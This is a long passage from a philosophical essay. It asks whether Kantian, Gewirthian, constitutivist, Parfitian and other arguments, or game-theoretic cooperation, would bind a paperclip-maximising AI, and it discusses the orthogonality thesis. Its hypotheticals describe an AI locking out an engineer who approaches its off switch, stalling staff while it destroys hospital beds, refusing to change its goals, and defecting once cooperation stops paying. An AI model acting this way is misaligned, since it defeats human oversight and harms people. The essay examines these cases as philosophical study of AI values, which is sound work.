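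The maximiser can pass this test. Suppose its principle is to turn any available metal into paperclips. If everyone followed it, there would be more paperclips, which is all the maximiser wants. Kant has a second test for such cases, and argues that nobody can consistently will a world in which people never help each other, because everyone sometimes needs help. The maximiser might need help too, but it can will a world in which everyone helps everyone else to make paperclips, which is no use to a hospital patient. A follower of Kant could reply that a rational agent must leave its special aims out of its principles. But critics ask why it must, and the argument assumes an answer in step 4.

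Kant also thought that rational beings are ends in themselves, whom nobody may treat merely as a means. This would protect the patients. He argued that every rational being thinks of its own existence as an end in itself, for reasons that apply equally to every other rational being. The maximiser might not think this way, because it values itself only as a device for making paperclips and would melt itself down if that produced more of them.

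Kant may have lost confidence in the argument. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he called our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason" that we can't derive from anything more basic. Many scholars think he had given up trying to prove the moral law from freedom. If so, he has little argument to give a mind that lacks this awareness.

If the argument worked, it would show that the moral law applies to the maximiser and that the maximiser would accept the law if it reasoned correctly. Kant thought a perfectly rational being would also always obey the law. But he admitted at the end of the *Groundwork* that human reason can't explain how pure reason could move anyone to act.

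### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tries to improve on Kant's argument. She starts from the fact that people can notice an impulse and ask whether to act on it.

1. A reflective agent needs a reason before she acts on an impulse.
2. She finds reasons in her ideas of who she is, such as a doctor or a friend. Korsgaard calls these *practical identities*.
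3. She could give up any one of these identities, but she needs some, because she is a being that has to act for reasons. Korsgaard calls this feature of her *humanity*.
4. So if she values anything, she must value her own humanity.
5. So she must value everyone else's humanity as well. (Critics reject this step.)

If the maximiser can reflect on its impulses and needs reasons to act, it too has "humanity" in this sense, which doesn't depend on species.

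Korsgaard gets from the value of her own humanity to the value of other people's by arguing that reasons are public, so nothing can be a reason for one person alone. She adapts Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there couldn't be a language only one person could understand. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, Korsgaard thinks you can't carry on as before, because you can't hear his words as mere noise, and in understanding them you acknowledge that he has given you a reason to stop.

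But people often understand a reason without sharing it. A poker player knows why her opponent wants an ace, but this gives her no reason to hand him one. The maximiser could likewise understand the patients' reasons for wanting their beds without sharing them.

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard puts more weight on unity. She argues that an agent must unify itself before it can act, since otherwise its movements would only be effects of its strongest impulse, and that it unifies itself by following Kant's law. The maximiser seems unified already, because every part of it serves one goal. Korsgaard, following Plato's description of the tyrant, would say that someone ruled by a single obsession is its slave and does not govern himself. This is plausible for a man whose obsession overrides his other wishes, but the maximiser has no other wishes to override.

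Korsgaard thinks obligations come from an agent's own reflection. She is trying to show both that morality applies to every agent and that any agent that reflected fully would accept its obligations and be moved by them. If step 5 fails, she has shown at most that the maximiser must value its own ability to choose.

### From "I need" to "I have a right"

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), avoided relying on public reasons. He begins with an agent that cares only about its own purposes and argues that it has to grant rights to others or contradict itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out his argument as a series of judgements that any agent must make:

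1. "My freedom and well-being are necessary goods."
2. "I must have freedom and well-being."
3. "Other persons should not interfere with my having freedom and well-being." (Critics reject this step.)
4. "I have rights to freedom and well-being."
5. "All agents have rights to freedom and well-being."

Gewirth defines *freedom* as control over one's own behaviour through unforced choice. *Well-being* covers whatever an agent generally needs to succeed. For humans this includes life and health, protection from theft and broken promises, and things that help them do more, such as education and income. A machine would need electricity and working parts. A burglar and a tomato grower have different purposes, but neither can achieve much without freedom and well-being.

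The move from step 4 to step 5 depends on consistency. The agent claimed rights only because it has purposes. Every other agent with purposes can make the same claim on the same grounds, so the first agent can't consistently accept its own claim and reject theirs. Gewirth concludes that agents must respect one another's freedom and well-being, and must also help those who can't secure these things for themselves, if helping doesn't require a comparable sacrifice.

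Gewirth argues only about what an agent has to think. He doesn't infer that agents have rights from the fact that they need things, which would cross the is-ought gap. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even a successful argument would therefore prove only that rational agents must *believe* that all agents have rights. Gewirth thought this made no practical difference because, in his view, a rational agent ought to do whatever it is logically required to think it ought to do.

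The difficult step is from needing something to being owed it. A general planning an ambush needs the enemy not to look behind the hill, but he doesn't think they have a duty not to look. Similarly, if an engineer is walking towards the maximiser's off switch, the maximiser needs her to stop, and may lock the door, without thinking that she ought to stop. Gewirth would say that an agent who denies that others should leave it alone accepts that they are permitted to interfere, which contradicts its judgement that it *must* have freedom. But the general can try to win without accepting any claim about what the enemy is permitted to do.

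Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming a right makes sense only where people have certain social rules. Without such rules, he wrote, claiming a right would be like presenting a cheque for payment in a society that had no money. The maximiser might never have used the idea of a right.

Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, defends Gewirth against several other critics. R. M. Hare had objected that if other people "prudentially ought" to leave me alone, doing so must be in *their* interest. Gewirth replied that "prudentially" describes the agent's own reasons for saying that others ought to leave it alone, not their reasons for doing so. This answers Hare, but Christopher McMahon asked why one agent's need should give any other agent a reason to act. I may have a good reason to make a demand that you have no reason to meet. James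 Sterba thought that the argument therefore shows only that each agent ought to protect its own freedom, which they could all do while fighting one another.

Bauhn answers that a prudent agent will identify with the role of a "generic agent", someone who wants to succeed in her actions in general. She knows that her purposes may change, for example from swimming the English Channel to writing a book, so she will value the freedom and well-being she would need for either. If she then claims rights simply as an agent, she has to grant them to all agents.

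The possibility that her purposes will change explains why she wants general abilities for herself, but not why she should want other people to have them, or why she should claim a *right* to them. It also gives the maximiser less reason to want them than it gives a person. A maximiser that came to prefer thimbles would make fewer paperclips, so the present maximiser would try to prevent the change rather than protect its future freedom to make thimbles.

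If Gewirth were right, a maximiser that denied the patients' rights would be contradicting itself. Every consistent agent would have to accept the requirement, and in Gewirth's sense it would apply to them all. It is less clear whether the requirement would motivate them. In 1956 Gewirth wrote that "reason of itself moves nothing", but by 1998 he held that being rational includes being motivated to do what reason requires. Bauhn reconciles the two views by pointing out that reason might move people when it combines with certain emotions. The maximiser may not have those emotions, and a contradiction in its beliefs about rights might not reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

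### Whether fully rational agents would want the same things

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith tried to connect morality with motivation more directly. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued roughly as follows:

1. What you have reason to do is what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational.
2. To be fully rational, you must have no false beliefs, know everything relevant, and have made your desires as coherent and unified as you can.
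3. All fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances. (Critics reject this step.)
4. One thing they would all want is that nobody should harm innocent people for trivial gains.
5. So every agent has a reason not to harm them.

A fully rational version of you wouldn't always want you to do what it would do itself. Smith discusses a squash player who has lost badly and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were calm and rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But if he is likely to lose control when he gets close, his rational self would want him to leave the court.

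Williams also explained a person's reasons by what sound deliberation would lead them to want, but he allowed that it could lead different people to want different things. Smith thought it would lead everyone to want the same things. His evidence was that moral argument often produces agreement, as it did about slavery. But this is agreement among humans, who start with many of the same emotions and much of the same upbringing. Even if all humans ended up wanting the same things, a maximiser might not, just as two Bayesians who see the same evidence can reach different conclusions if they start with different assumptions.

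Smith thinks rationality can give us new desires as well as tidy up the ones we have. Someone who cares about each of her friends might see that a general concern for people would make better sense of these attachments, and so acquire that concern. The same process would take the paperclip maximiser from wanting particular paperclips to wanting all paperclips, but it already wants all paperclips, and its desires are about as coherent and unified as desires can be. Smith accepts that if fully rational agents would not converge on the same desires, there are no moral facts of the kind he describes.

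In later work, Smith argued that an ideal agent would want to support the use of rational capacities and not interfere with it. Such an agent relies on its later self to reason well and carry out its plans, so it has to care about that self's capacities. Smith then extended this concern to other agents. Critics can object, as they do to Korsgaard and Gewirth, that an agent could care about its own capacities without caring about anyone else's.

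Smith also held that anyone who judges an act to be right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. David Brink had objected in 1986 that there could be amoralists, who know what is right and don't want to do it. Smith answered that such people don't understand what "right" means. He compared them to a woman, blind from birth, who uses a machine to feel differences in the light that surfaces reflect. She applies colour words correctly but doesn't understand them. Sinhababu's *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal* replies that the blind woman lacks an experience, not a motive. If amoralists are like her, they might be missing a feeling, but this doesn't show that anyone who understood rightness would be motivated by it.

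If Smith's argument worked, it would establish more than any of the others. Moral reasons would apply to every agent, and every fully rational agent would accept them and be moved by them. This is a claim about what full rationality involves, not a prediction that more intelligent machines will be kinder. The argument depends on all fully rational agents converging in their desires, and Smith's evidence for that convergence comes only from humans.

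### Agony and future Tuesdays

Parfit didn't try to derive reasons from agency. He thought that we can see that some things matter, and that agony is the clearest case. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, explains the argument that Parfit made in *On What Matters* (2011):

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it. (Street rejects this step.)
2. If all reasons came from what people now want, someone who did not care about his future agony would have no reason to avoid it.
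3. So some reasons do not come from what people now want.

Masochists are not an exception, because the argument concerns experiences that are entirely unpleasant and lead to nothing the sufferer values.

Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is meant to make the first step convincing. But we could explain his irrationality without that step, because he minds the same pain on a Wednesday and so his distinction is arbitrary. Chappell points out that he could fix this by ceasing to care about *any* future agony, and he would be even worse off. Chappell thinks consistency isn't enough, because the man also has to respond to agony as it merits.

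The maximiser makes no such arbitrary distinctions. It values a paperclip made on Tuesday as much as one made on Wednesday, and a paperclip made by a rival as much as one of its own. If irrationality consisted only of making arbitrary distinctions, the maximiser might be more rational than most people. To criticise it, Parfit needs the stronger claim that agony itself merits a response.

David Sobel rejects the second step. He suggests that someone who believes reasons come from desires can add the principle that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. On Tuesday the man will desperately want the pain to stop, so on Monday he already has a reason to choose the milder operation. Chappell answers that the principle gives the man a reason to avoid the agony but no reason to *want* to avoid it. It also puts the desire to escape agony on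 the same level as an equally strong desire to count blades of grass.

Both men are discussing a person's own agony, but the patients need the maximiser to care about theirs. Parfit made an argument against rational egoists in *Reasons and Persons* that might help. Rational egoists think that everyone should pursue their own interests over their whole lives. They say it is irrational to prefer a small benefit today to a much larger one next year just because it comes sooner, since a pain feels as bad next year as it does today. But a pain also feels as bad in someone else as it does in me. If the timing of a pain doesn't matter because it doesn't change how the pain feels, then whose pain it is shouldn't matter either.

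This is a good argument against egoists, but they can respond in two ways. They can care about everyone's pain at every time, or they can say that only what they want *now* gives them reasons, and so give no special weight to their own future. Parfit thought either position was more stable than egoism. The maximiser takes the second position, and its present desire is for paperclips.

If the maximiser can't feel pain, Parfit's first step doesn't help the patients in practice, because it only gives the maximiser a reason to avoid something that will never happen to it. Parfit would add that the patients' agony also gives the maximiser a reason, because of how agony feels to them. He may be right, but the examples about a person's own future don't prove it. At best, Parfit shows that the maximiser has a reason, which it might still not act on. He thought a reason's authority was separate from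 its power to motivate, and the man in his example chooses Tuesday's pain despite knowing all about it.

### Hoping for pleasure

Sinhababu wants a morality that holds for every possible moral perceiver, as Kant did, but he thinks we can discover it by experience. He also gives up on showing that everyone has reasons to act morally. He argues about what everyone should *feel*:

1. Something is good if and only if it should please all moral perceivers.
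2. Something should please a perceiver if and only if it makes her pleasure accurate.
3. Only pleasure makes pleasure accurate for all perceivers. (Critics can reject this step.)
4. So something is good if and only if it is pleasure.

To see why Sinhababu moves from action to feeling, suppose you are one of the six people who might die in the Footbridge trolley case, but you don't know which. Your chance of dying is 1 in 6 if the bystander pushes and 5 in 6 otherwise. Sinhababu concludes that all six of you should hope for the push, whereas people who consider what the bystander ought to do often answer that pushing is wrong.

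The second step treats feelings such as hope and horror as ways of perceiving the world. Someone who is delighted by a famine has an inaccurate feeling about it, just as someone who sees a triangle as a trapezoid has an inaccurate experience of it. For the third step, Sinhababu points to representations that are accurate when they resemble what they represent. "Vroom" is a better word for the sound of a car than "oink" because it sounds more like one. If you feel sad when you empathise with a friend who is actually happy, you have misrepresented how she feels. Hope is pleasant, so by this standard it is accurate when we hope for something pleasant.

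Many accurate representations don't resemble what they represent. A smoke alarm is accurate if it goes off when there is smoke, though it sounds nothing like smoke. Sinhababu considers a similar theory, that a feeling represents whatever regularly causes it. He rejects it for morality because different things please different creatures, so aliens who were pleased by famine might be feeling accurately. He prefers resemblance because it is the simplest theory that gives every perceiver the same standard. But someone who doubts that there is a universal standard could conclude that moral feelings have none. Sinhababu accepts that this view is coherent, so he has to show that it is false. The simplicity of his theory is not much evidence of that unless we already believe that morality is universal.

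His conclusion might not protect the patients anyway. Sinhababu imagines future botanists breeding plants that feel great pleasure, and astronauts growing fields of them on lifeless planets, and he thinks everyone should hope for this. If a machine cleared the hospital to grow enough of these plants, their pleasure could outweigh what the patients lost, and his view would then imply that everyone should hope the machine succeeds.

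Sinhababu defines moral perceivers as beings that can be pleased or displeased and that take these feelings to be about something objective. A maximiser that feels nothing isn't one of them, so there is nothing it should hope for. His theory still allows others to judge it. An act is wrong if it should displease all perceivers, so if the maximiser causes great suffering for the sake of paperclips, every being that can feel anger should be angry about it. The maximiser might accept this without being moved, since on Sinhababu's view moral beliefs motivate people only when combined with a desire. He would say the same of a maximiser that felt pleasure. Its delight in a growing pile of paperclips would be inaccurate, but knowing this would not give it any desire to stop.

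### Coherent eccentrics

In her 2009 paper defending Parfit's man, Street discussed characters she called *ideally coherent eccentrics*. They know all the facts, make no mistakes in reasoning, and have values that fit together perfectly, but these values are terrible or bizarre. One, invented by Allan Gibbard in reply to Korsgaard, is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. Another, from the American philosopher John Rawls, wants to spend his life counting blades of grass.

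If such a Caligula is possible, Smith is wrong that all fully informed and coherent agents would converge, and Korsgaard is wrong that valuing anything commits an agent to valuing everyone's humanity. Street concludes that valuing something does not by itself commit an agent to any particular moral duties.

Since Street thinks that reasons depend on an agent's own values, she accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people. Many philosophers think that a theory with this result must be false. Street answers partly by separating moral reasons from reasons overall. We can say that the torture is immoral and that Caligula is evil, and do everything we can to stop him. But we can't truthfully say that he has most reason to stop. She also thinks that, as with Parfit's man, we picture someone too much like ourselves. The historical Caligula presumably wanted to be safe as well as cruel,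 and his own guards killed him, so he had good reasons to behave better. Street's Caligula has no wishes that conflict with his cruelty.

Parfit's man is harder to imagine as coherent. If he is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays, his preferences change at midnight, when Tuesday arrives and he begins to mind the pain. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes Street's point that his earlier selves would then be in conflict with his Tuesday self and would try to make sure he went through with the agony. The post warns that such changes complicate the case, because he may seem irrational for repeatedly undoing his own plans rather than for being indifferent to pain.

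Being able to describe an eccentric doesn't prove that one is possible. People could describe squaring the circle with a ruler and compass long before 1882, when Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it can't be done. Caligula's values may likewise contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed. But unlike Lindemann's proof, the proofs that Korsgaard and Gewirth offer both depend on a step that Caligula can reject without giving up anything he values, the step from claims about his own agency to claims about other people's.

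### Declining to be an agent

*Constitutivism* is the view that being an agent at all commits one to certain norms. Korsgaard defends a version of it, as does Smith in his later work. Enoch (2006) objected in *Agency, shmagency* that even if nobody could be an agent without accepting moral requirements, those requirements would bind only those who have a reason to be agents.

If you don't move your bishop diagonally, you aren't playing chess, but this matters only if you have a reason to play. Enoch makes the same point about agency. He imagines a being who is told that it can't count as an agent unless it aims to constitute itself as Korsgaard describes. It replies that it is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks that aim. To criticise the shmagent, we would have to show that it has a reason to be an agent. That reason couldn't come from the norms of agency, so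 agency would not be the source of all reasons.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues that the comparison with chess fails for two reasons. First, every other activity is an exercise of agency, including playing chess or deliberately giving it up. Second, you can stop playing chess while you consider whether it is worth playing, but you are still an agent while you consider whether agency is worth having, because you are weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even someone deciding whether to kill himself follows the standards of agency while he decides. A shmagent who asks "Why should I be an agent?" and wants a good answer is therefore already acting as an agent.

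Enoch doubts that rules have authority over us just because we can't escape them. A prisoner forced to play chess every day for the rest of his life might still have no reason to try to win, and could move the pieces around until the guards let him stop.

Other constitutivists think that whether we have a reason to be agents matters less than it seems. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency could give agents reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. Parenthood may work like this, since people who had no good reason to have a child still have reasons to feed it. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overrated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority.

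These are reasonable answers to a philosopher who pretends to be a shmagent, but they are less help against a real one. Ferrero accepts that a being could be completely indifferent to agency, but argues that it couldn't take part in an argument and also be indifferent to reasons. Such a being might not want to take part, though. Or it might argue only as a means, as the maximiser would if it kept the hospital staff talking while it melted the beds. It would have to say things that sounded like reasons, but it wouldn't have to treat any of them as a reason to stop.

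Ferrero also leaves aside whether moral norms can be derived from agency at all, and without such a derivation constitutivists will find it difficult to show that morality binds the maximiser. If an agent is anything that pursues goals by choosing means, the maximiser is certainly an agent, but the only norms that obviously follow are ones it already obeys, such as not wasting wire. If an agent must also treat other people's reasons as reasons for itself, then agents are committed to something like morality. But the maximiser isn't an agent in that sense, and it can make just as many paperclips without being one.

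## Whether intelligence or cooperation would lead other minds to human values

A mind that can reject every argument for morality without contradicting itself might still end up with something like human values. Some people expect this because they think intelligence leads minds to the moral truth. Others expect it because minds that live together need rules, and similar rules tend to work for everyone. Both groups are predicting how minds would develop, so showing that the paperclip maximiser is consistent doesn't refute them.

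### Possible minds and likely minds

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles on a graph, where each point is a possible agent. By "intelligence" he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could use that skill to calculate digits of pi forever, or to count the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to become stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

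Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with almost any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent could hardly function while pursuing them. He argues separately for two senses of "can exist", that such an agent is possible in theory and that people could build one.

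He supports the theoretical claim with AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that is extremely good at collecting whatever reward someone specifies. No computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine asking an agent like it to design the best paperclip-making machine that could exist in our world. That machine would be possible even though the agent that designed it is not.

To support the practical claim, Armstrong imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Engineers could connect it to a machine of ordinary intelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine would ask which of its options led to the most paperclips and choose that one, so together they would act like a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. A critic could reply that any sufficiently clever oracle would see what the machine was doing and refuse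 to answer, but this assumes that clever systems come to care about morality, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong accepts that his arguments make the practical claim more likely but do not prove it.

Neither claim establishes how common such minds would be, since that depends on how minds are made. Bostrom notes that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes it as the claim that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from this modest claim to the much stronger one that an AI is extremely unlikely to have good goals. The name encourages this mistake because some people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Every combination of intelligence and goals might be possible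 even if intelligent minds were usually kind, just as a very tall person can weigh very little even though tall people usually weigh more. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls an absolute separation between intelligence and values unrealistic, an objection that is strongest against claims about which minds are likely.

Human history offers some evidence about both claims. Armstrong lists brilliant scientists with very different morals, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became a murderer, so high intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour in humans. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. This is more relevant to whether intelligence makes good behaviour likely, but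 the Nazis drove out many leading scientists because they were Jewish, so their opposition doesn't show that intelligence made them moral. All these scientists were also human, and could respond to moral arguments with feelings that another mind might lack.

### Three claims that together imply convergence

Reasoning alone would lead every capable mind to morality if three claims were true:

1. There are moral facts, which don't depend on what anyone feels or believes.
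2. Any sufficiently capable mind would find them.
3. Finding them would motivate it enough to act on them.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Most of the views already discussed reject at least one of its claims.

| View | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Hume | That morality is independent of feeling, and that knowing a truth is enough to motivate anyone |
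| Street | That any truths about value are independent of what creatures value |
| Moral scepticism | That minds can find out what the moral facts are |
| Parfit's realism | That recognising a moral reason must motivate |
| Yudkowsky | That a mind which works out what is right must care about it |
| Kant and Smith | None of them for a fully rational mind, though a merely clever one might not qualify |

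Bostrom thinks his orthogonality thesis could hold even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them. A mind might plan superbly but lack some faculty it needs to understand those facts, or it might be intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. The essay *the domain of orthogonality* argues instead that moral truths with this power would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph of intelligence against goals.

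Who is right depends on how minds find moral facts. If finding them requires a special faculty, a mind could be brilliant without it, as a deaf person can be a brilliant engineer. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer think people recognise Sidgwick's principle by reason, and a superb planner could hardly lack reason altogether. According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond to moral features of a situation may depend on the same abilities as learning about the rest of the world. If so, engineers might find it hard to remove a mind's ability to learn morality without damaging its ability to learn other things.

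A superintelligent mind would plausibly at least understand what people mean by right and wrong. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises arguments that assume it would have only a primitive grasp of morality. But Dung points out that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not skill at moral reasoning. A maximiser could reason about ethics better than anyone else and still have no wish to act on its conclusions.

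One version of the claim about motivation, *internalism*, holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. This may seem to rule out a maximiser that understands morality and kills anyway. Dung answers that internalism is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, and doesn't predict how knowledge will change a mind. If the maximiser says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist can deny that it meant what it said, as Smith did with amoralists, but this wouldn't make the maximiser any less dangerous.

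This makes it hard to establish the claims about discovery and motivation together. If "finding" a moral fact only means being able to state it and apply it correctly, an intelligent mind could probably find it, but the example of psychopaths suggests that the mind might not care about it. If finding the fact also requires caring about it, finding it will always bring motivation, but intelligence may not be enough to find it.

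In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the answers were unrelated, about 27% would accept or lean towards both. The real figure is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and the maximiser might be neither.

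If all three claims were true, minds would converge on the moral facts, but those facts might not match human values. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If the moral truth is that we should produce as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligent AI that acted on it would replace us with whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Whether a clever mind would reconsider its goals

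Humans sometimes decide that their goals are not worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ask why a superintelligent machine wouldn't do the same. They distinguish *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal, from *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on what matters in a situation. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

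A chess program has a lot of instrumental intelligence but is no threat, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it needs electricity, that people can switch it off, and that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon argue that if it can think about all this, it is arbitrary to suppose that it can't also think that some things matter more than winning. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but doubt that it holds for the general intelligence that would make a machine dangerous.

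Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could consider any thought that a human can, but considering a thought doesn't mean concluding that it is true. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. If a machine only wants to win at Go, and "more important" means "leads to more wins" to it, then it will correctly conclude that nothing is more important than winning.

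He applies the same reasoning to a maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each choice would produce, and by that standard it should nearly always keep its present goal. Bostrom calls this tendency *goal-content integrity*.

Müller and Cannon could answer that some goals really are more important, whatever the machine means by "important". Häggström concedes that if the three convergence claims are true, most of his reasoning fails. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that another goal was better and switch to it. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of that kind.

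The dispute therefore depends on the same three claims. Müller and Cannon consider two ways to defend the orthogonality thesis or the fear that a superintelligent machine might be dangerous. One is to assume that no goal is better than any other, which amounts to denying moral facts. The other is to assume that a machine might see that its goal was bad and still not be motivated to change it. They think that anyone who relies on either assumption should argue for it. This is reasonable, but people who expect convergence need to defend all three claims, while their opponents need only one to be false.

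Human reflection isn't a good guide to what the maximiser would do. Häggström suggests that people try out different goals partly because they don't know clearly what they want. They also have many goals, and can use some to judge others. A lawyer who works every weekend may decide that her career matters less to her than her children. The maximiser has no other goal that could make it doubt the one it has. Müller and Cannon's objection is more convincing for a mind with many loosely connected goals. Such a mind might well give up some of them after reflection, but the goals it kept would depend on those it started with.

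Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures a mind's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, while every path ends at the same place if the three convergence claims are right. There might instead be a moderate number of end points, each reached by the minds that start near it. Two equally intelligent minds could then reflect for a very long time and still end up with different values.

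Armstrong doubts that many different goals would converge on the same few. A maximiser redesigning itself to become cleverer would try to keep its goal, so convergence would require those efforts to fail, and the resulting errors might just as easily scatter minds among a wider range of goals. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The joke works for chess computers, but Müller and Cannon would say that these machines lack general intelligence.

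Other agents can give a mind a reason to change its goals. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find, but if it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Bostrom describes a gentler case, in which potential partners can inspect an agent's goals and will make deals only if they trust it. The agent might then adopt keeping its promises as a final goal. In both cases the mind changes its goals because of what others can do for it or to it, not because it has discovered any moral facts.

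### Rules that social minds might share

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) distinguishes two ways an AI might come to share human values without being forced to. If moral realism is true, the AI might discover *objective* values as it might discover a mathematical proof, and an extraterrestrial could discover the same ones. Or it might adopt *convergently evolved* values, which different social species develop because they face similar problems, much as sharks and dolphins, though only distantly related, both have streamlined bodies because they swim fast. Sekatskaya thinks any social species is likely to have a rule against killing members of its own group, since groups without one would tend to die out.

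Values of the second kind don't require moral facts. A rule can spread because groups that follow it do better, and a mind that understands this can follow the rule for the sake of goals it already has. Bostrom, too, thinks intelligent social aliens might be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and care about their reputation. But he adds that an artificial mind needn't care about any of these for their own sake.

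Convergence could also produce rules that humans would find terrible, such as the duty to kill their brothers that Darwin imagined among people raised like hive bees. To predict which rules other minds would adopt, we need to know what each gains from cooperating and loses when cooperation fails.

### When cooperation pays

Game theorists study this with the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two minds each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. For example, each might deliver the goods it promised or send an empty box. The table shows one mind's points, and the game is the same for the other. Points measure whatever a mind wants, so they could stand for paperclips or happy children.

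| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 |

If they play only once, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game can change this. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* that they will play again. Suppose also that each uses permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of

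3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *p*).

A player who defects now gets 5 points in this round and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of

5 + *p* + *p*² + … = 5 + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

*p* ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what a player gains by cheating once. The bottom is the difference between the payoff for cheating successfully and the payoff per round after cooperation breaks down. If *p* is 0.9, a player can expect 30 points from cooperating and 14 from defecting. Neither player has to like the other or believe that cheating is wrong, so a paperclip maximiser and a thimble maximiser could trade honestly for years.

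Now suppose that one player is much stronger and gets 2.8 points per round after cooperation breaks down, because it can manage almost as well alone. Its threshold becomes

(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.91.

If the probability of another round is 0.8, the stronger player can expect 15 points from cooperating and 16.2 from defecting, so it defects. The weaker player's threshold is still 0.5, so it is willing to cooperate, but it has no reason to if it expects the stronger player to defect.

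If the stronger player gets 3 points after a breakdown, its threshold is 1, so it would need to be certain of another round every time. If it gets more than 3, no value of *p* is high enough. Permanent retaliation is then no longer a threat, because the stronger player does better after cooperation breaks down than while it lasts.

Even for equals, the game shows only that cooperation *can* last. If each player expects the other always to defect, neither gains by cooperating alone, so two intelligent minds could remain stuck with 1 point each per round. Unfair arrangements can last too. Suppose one player always cooperates while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting. They average 1.5 and 4 points per round, respectively. If any departure from this arrangement leads to permanent defection, both do best to continue as long as *p* is at least about 0.84, because even the exploited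 player averages more than the 1 point per round from mutual defection. Deference to superiors, one of the seven values in Curry and colleagues' survey, might sometimes work like this.

### Those who cannot retaliate

The repeated game explains well why minds with roughly equal power might keep promises, return favours and leave each other's property alone. Their rules would resemble part of human morality even if their feelings did not. But Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its goals. A mind that adopted promise-keeping as a final goal, as in Bostrom's example, would be more reliable, though it would still owe nothing to anyone it hadn't made a promise to.

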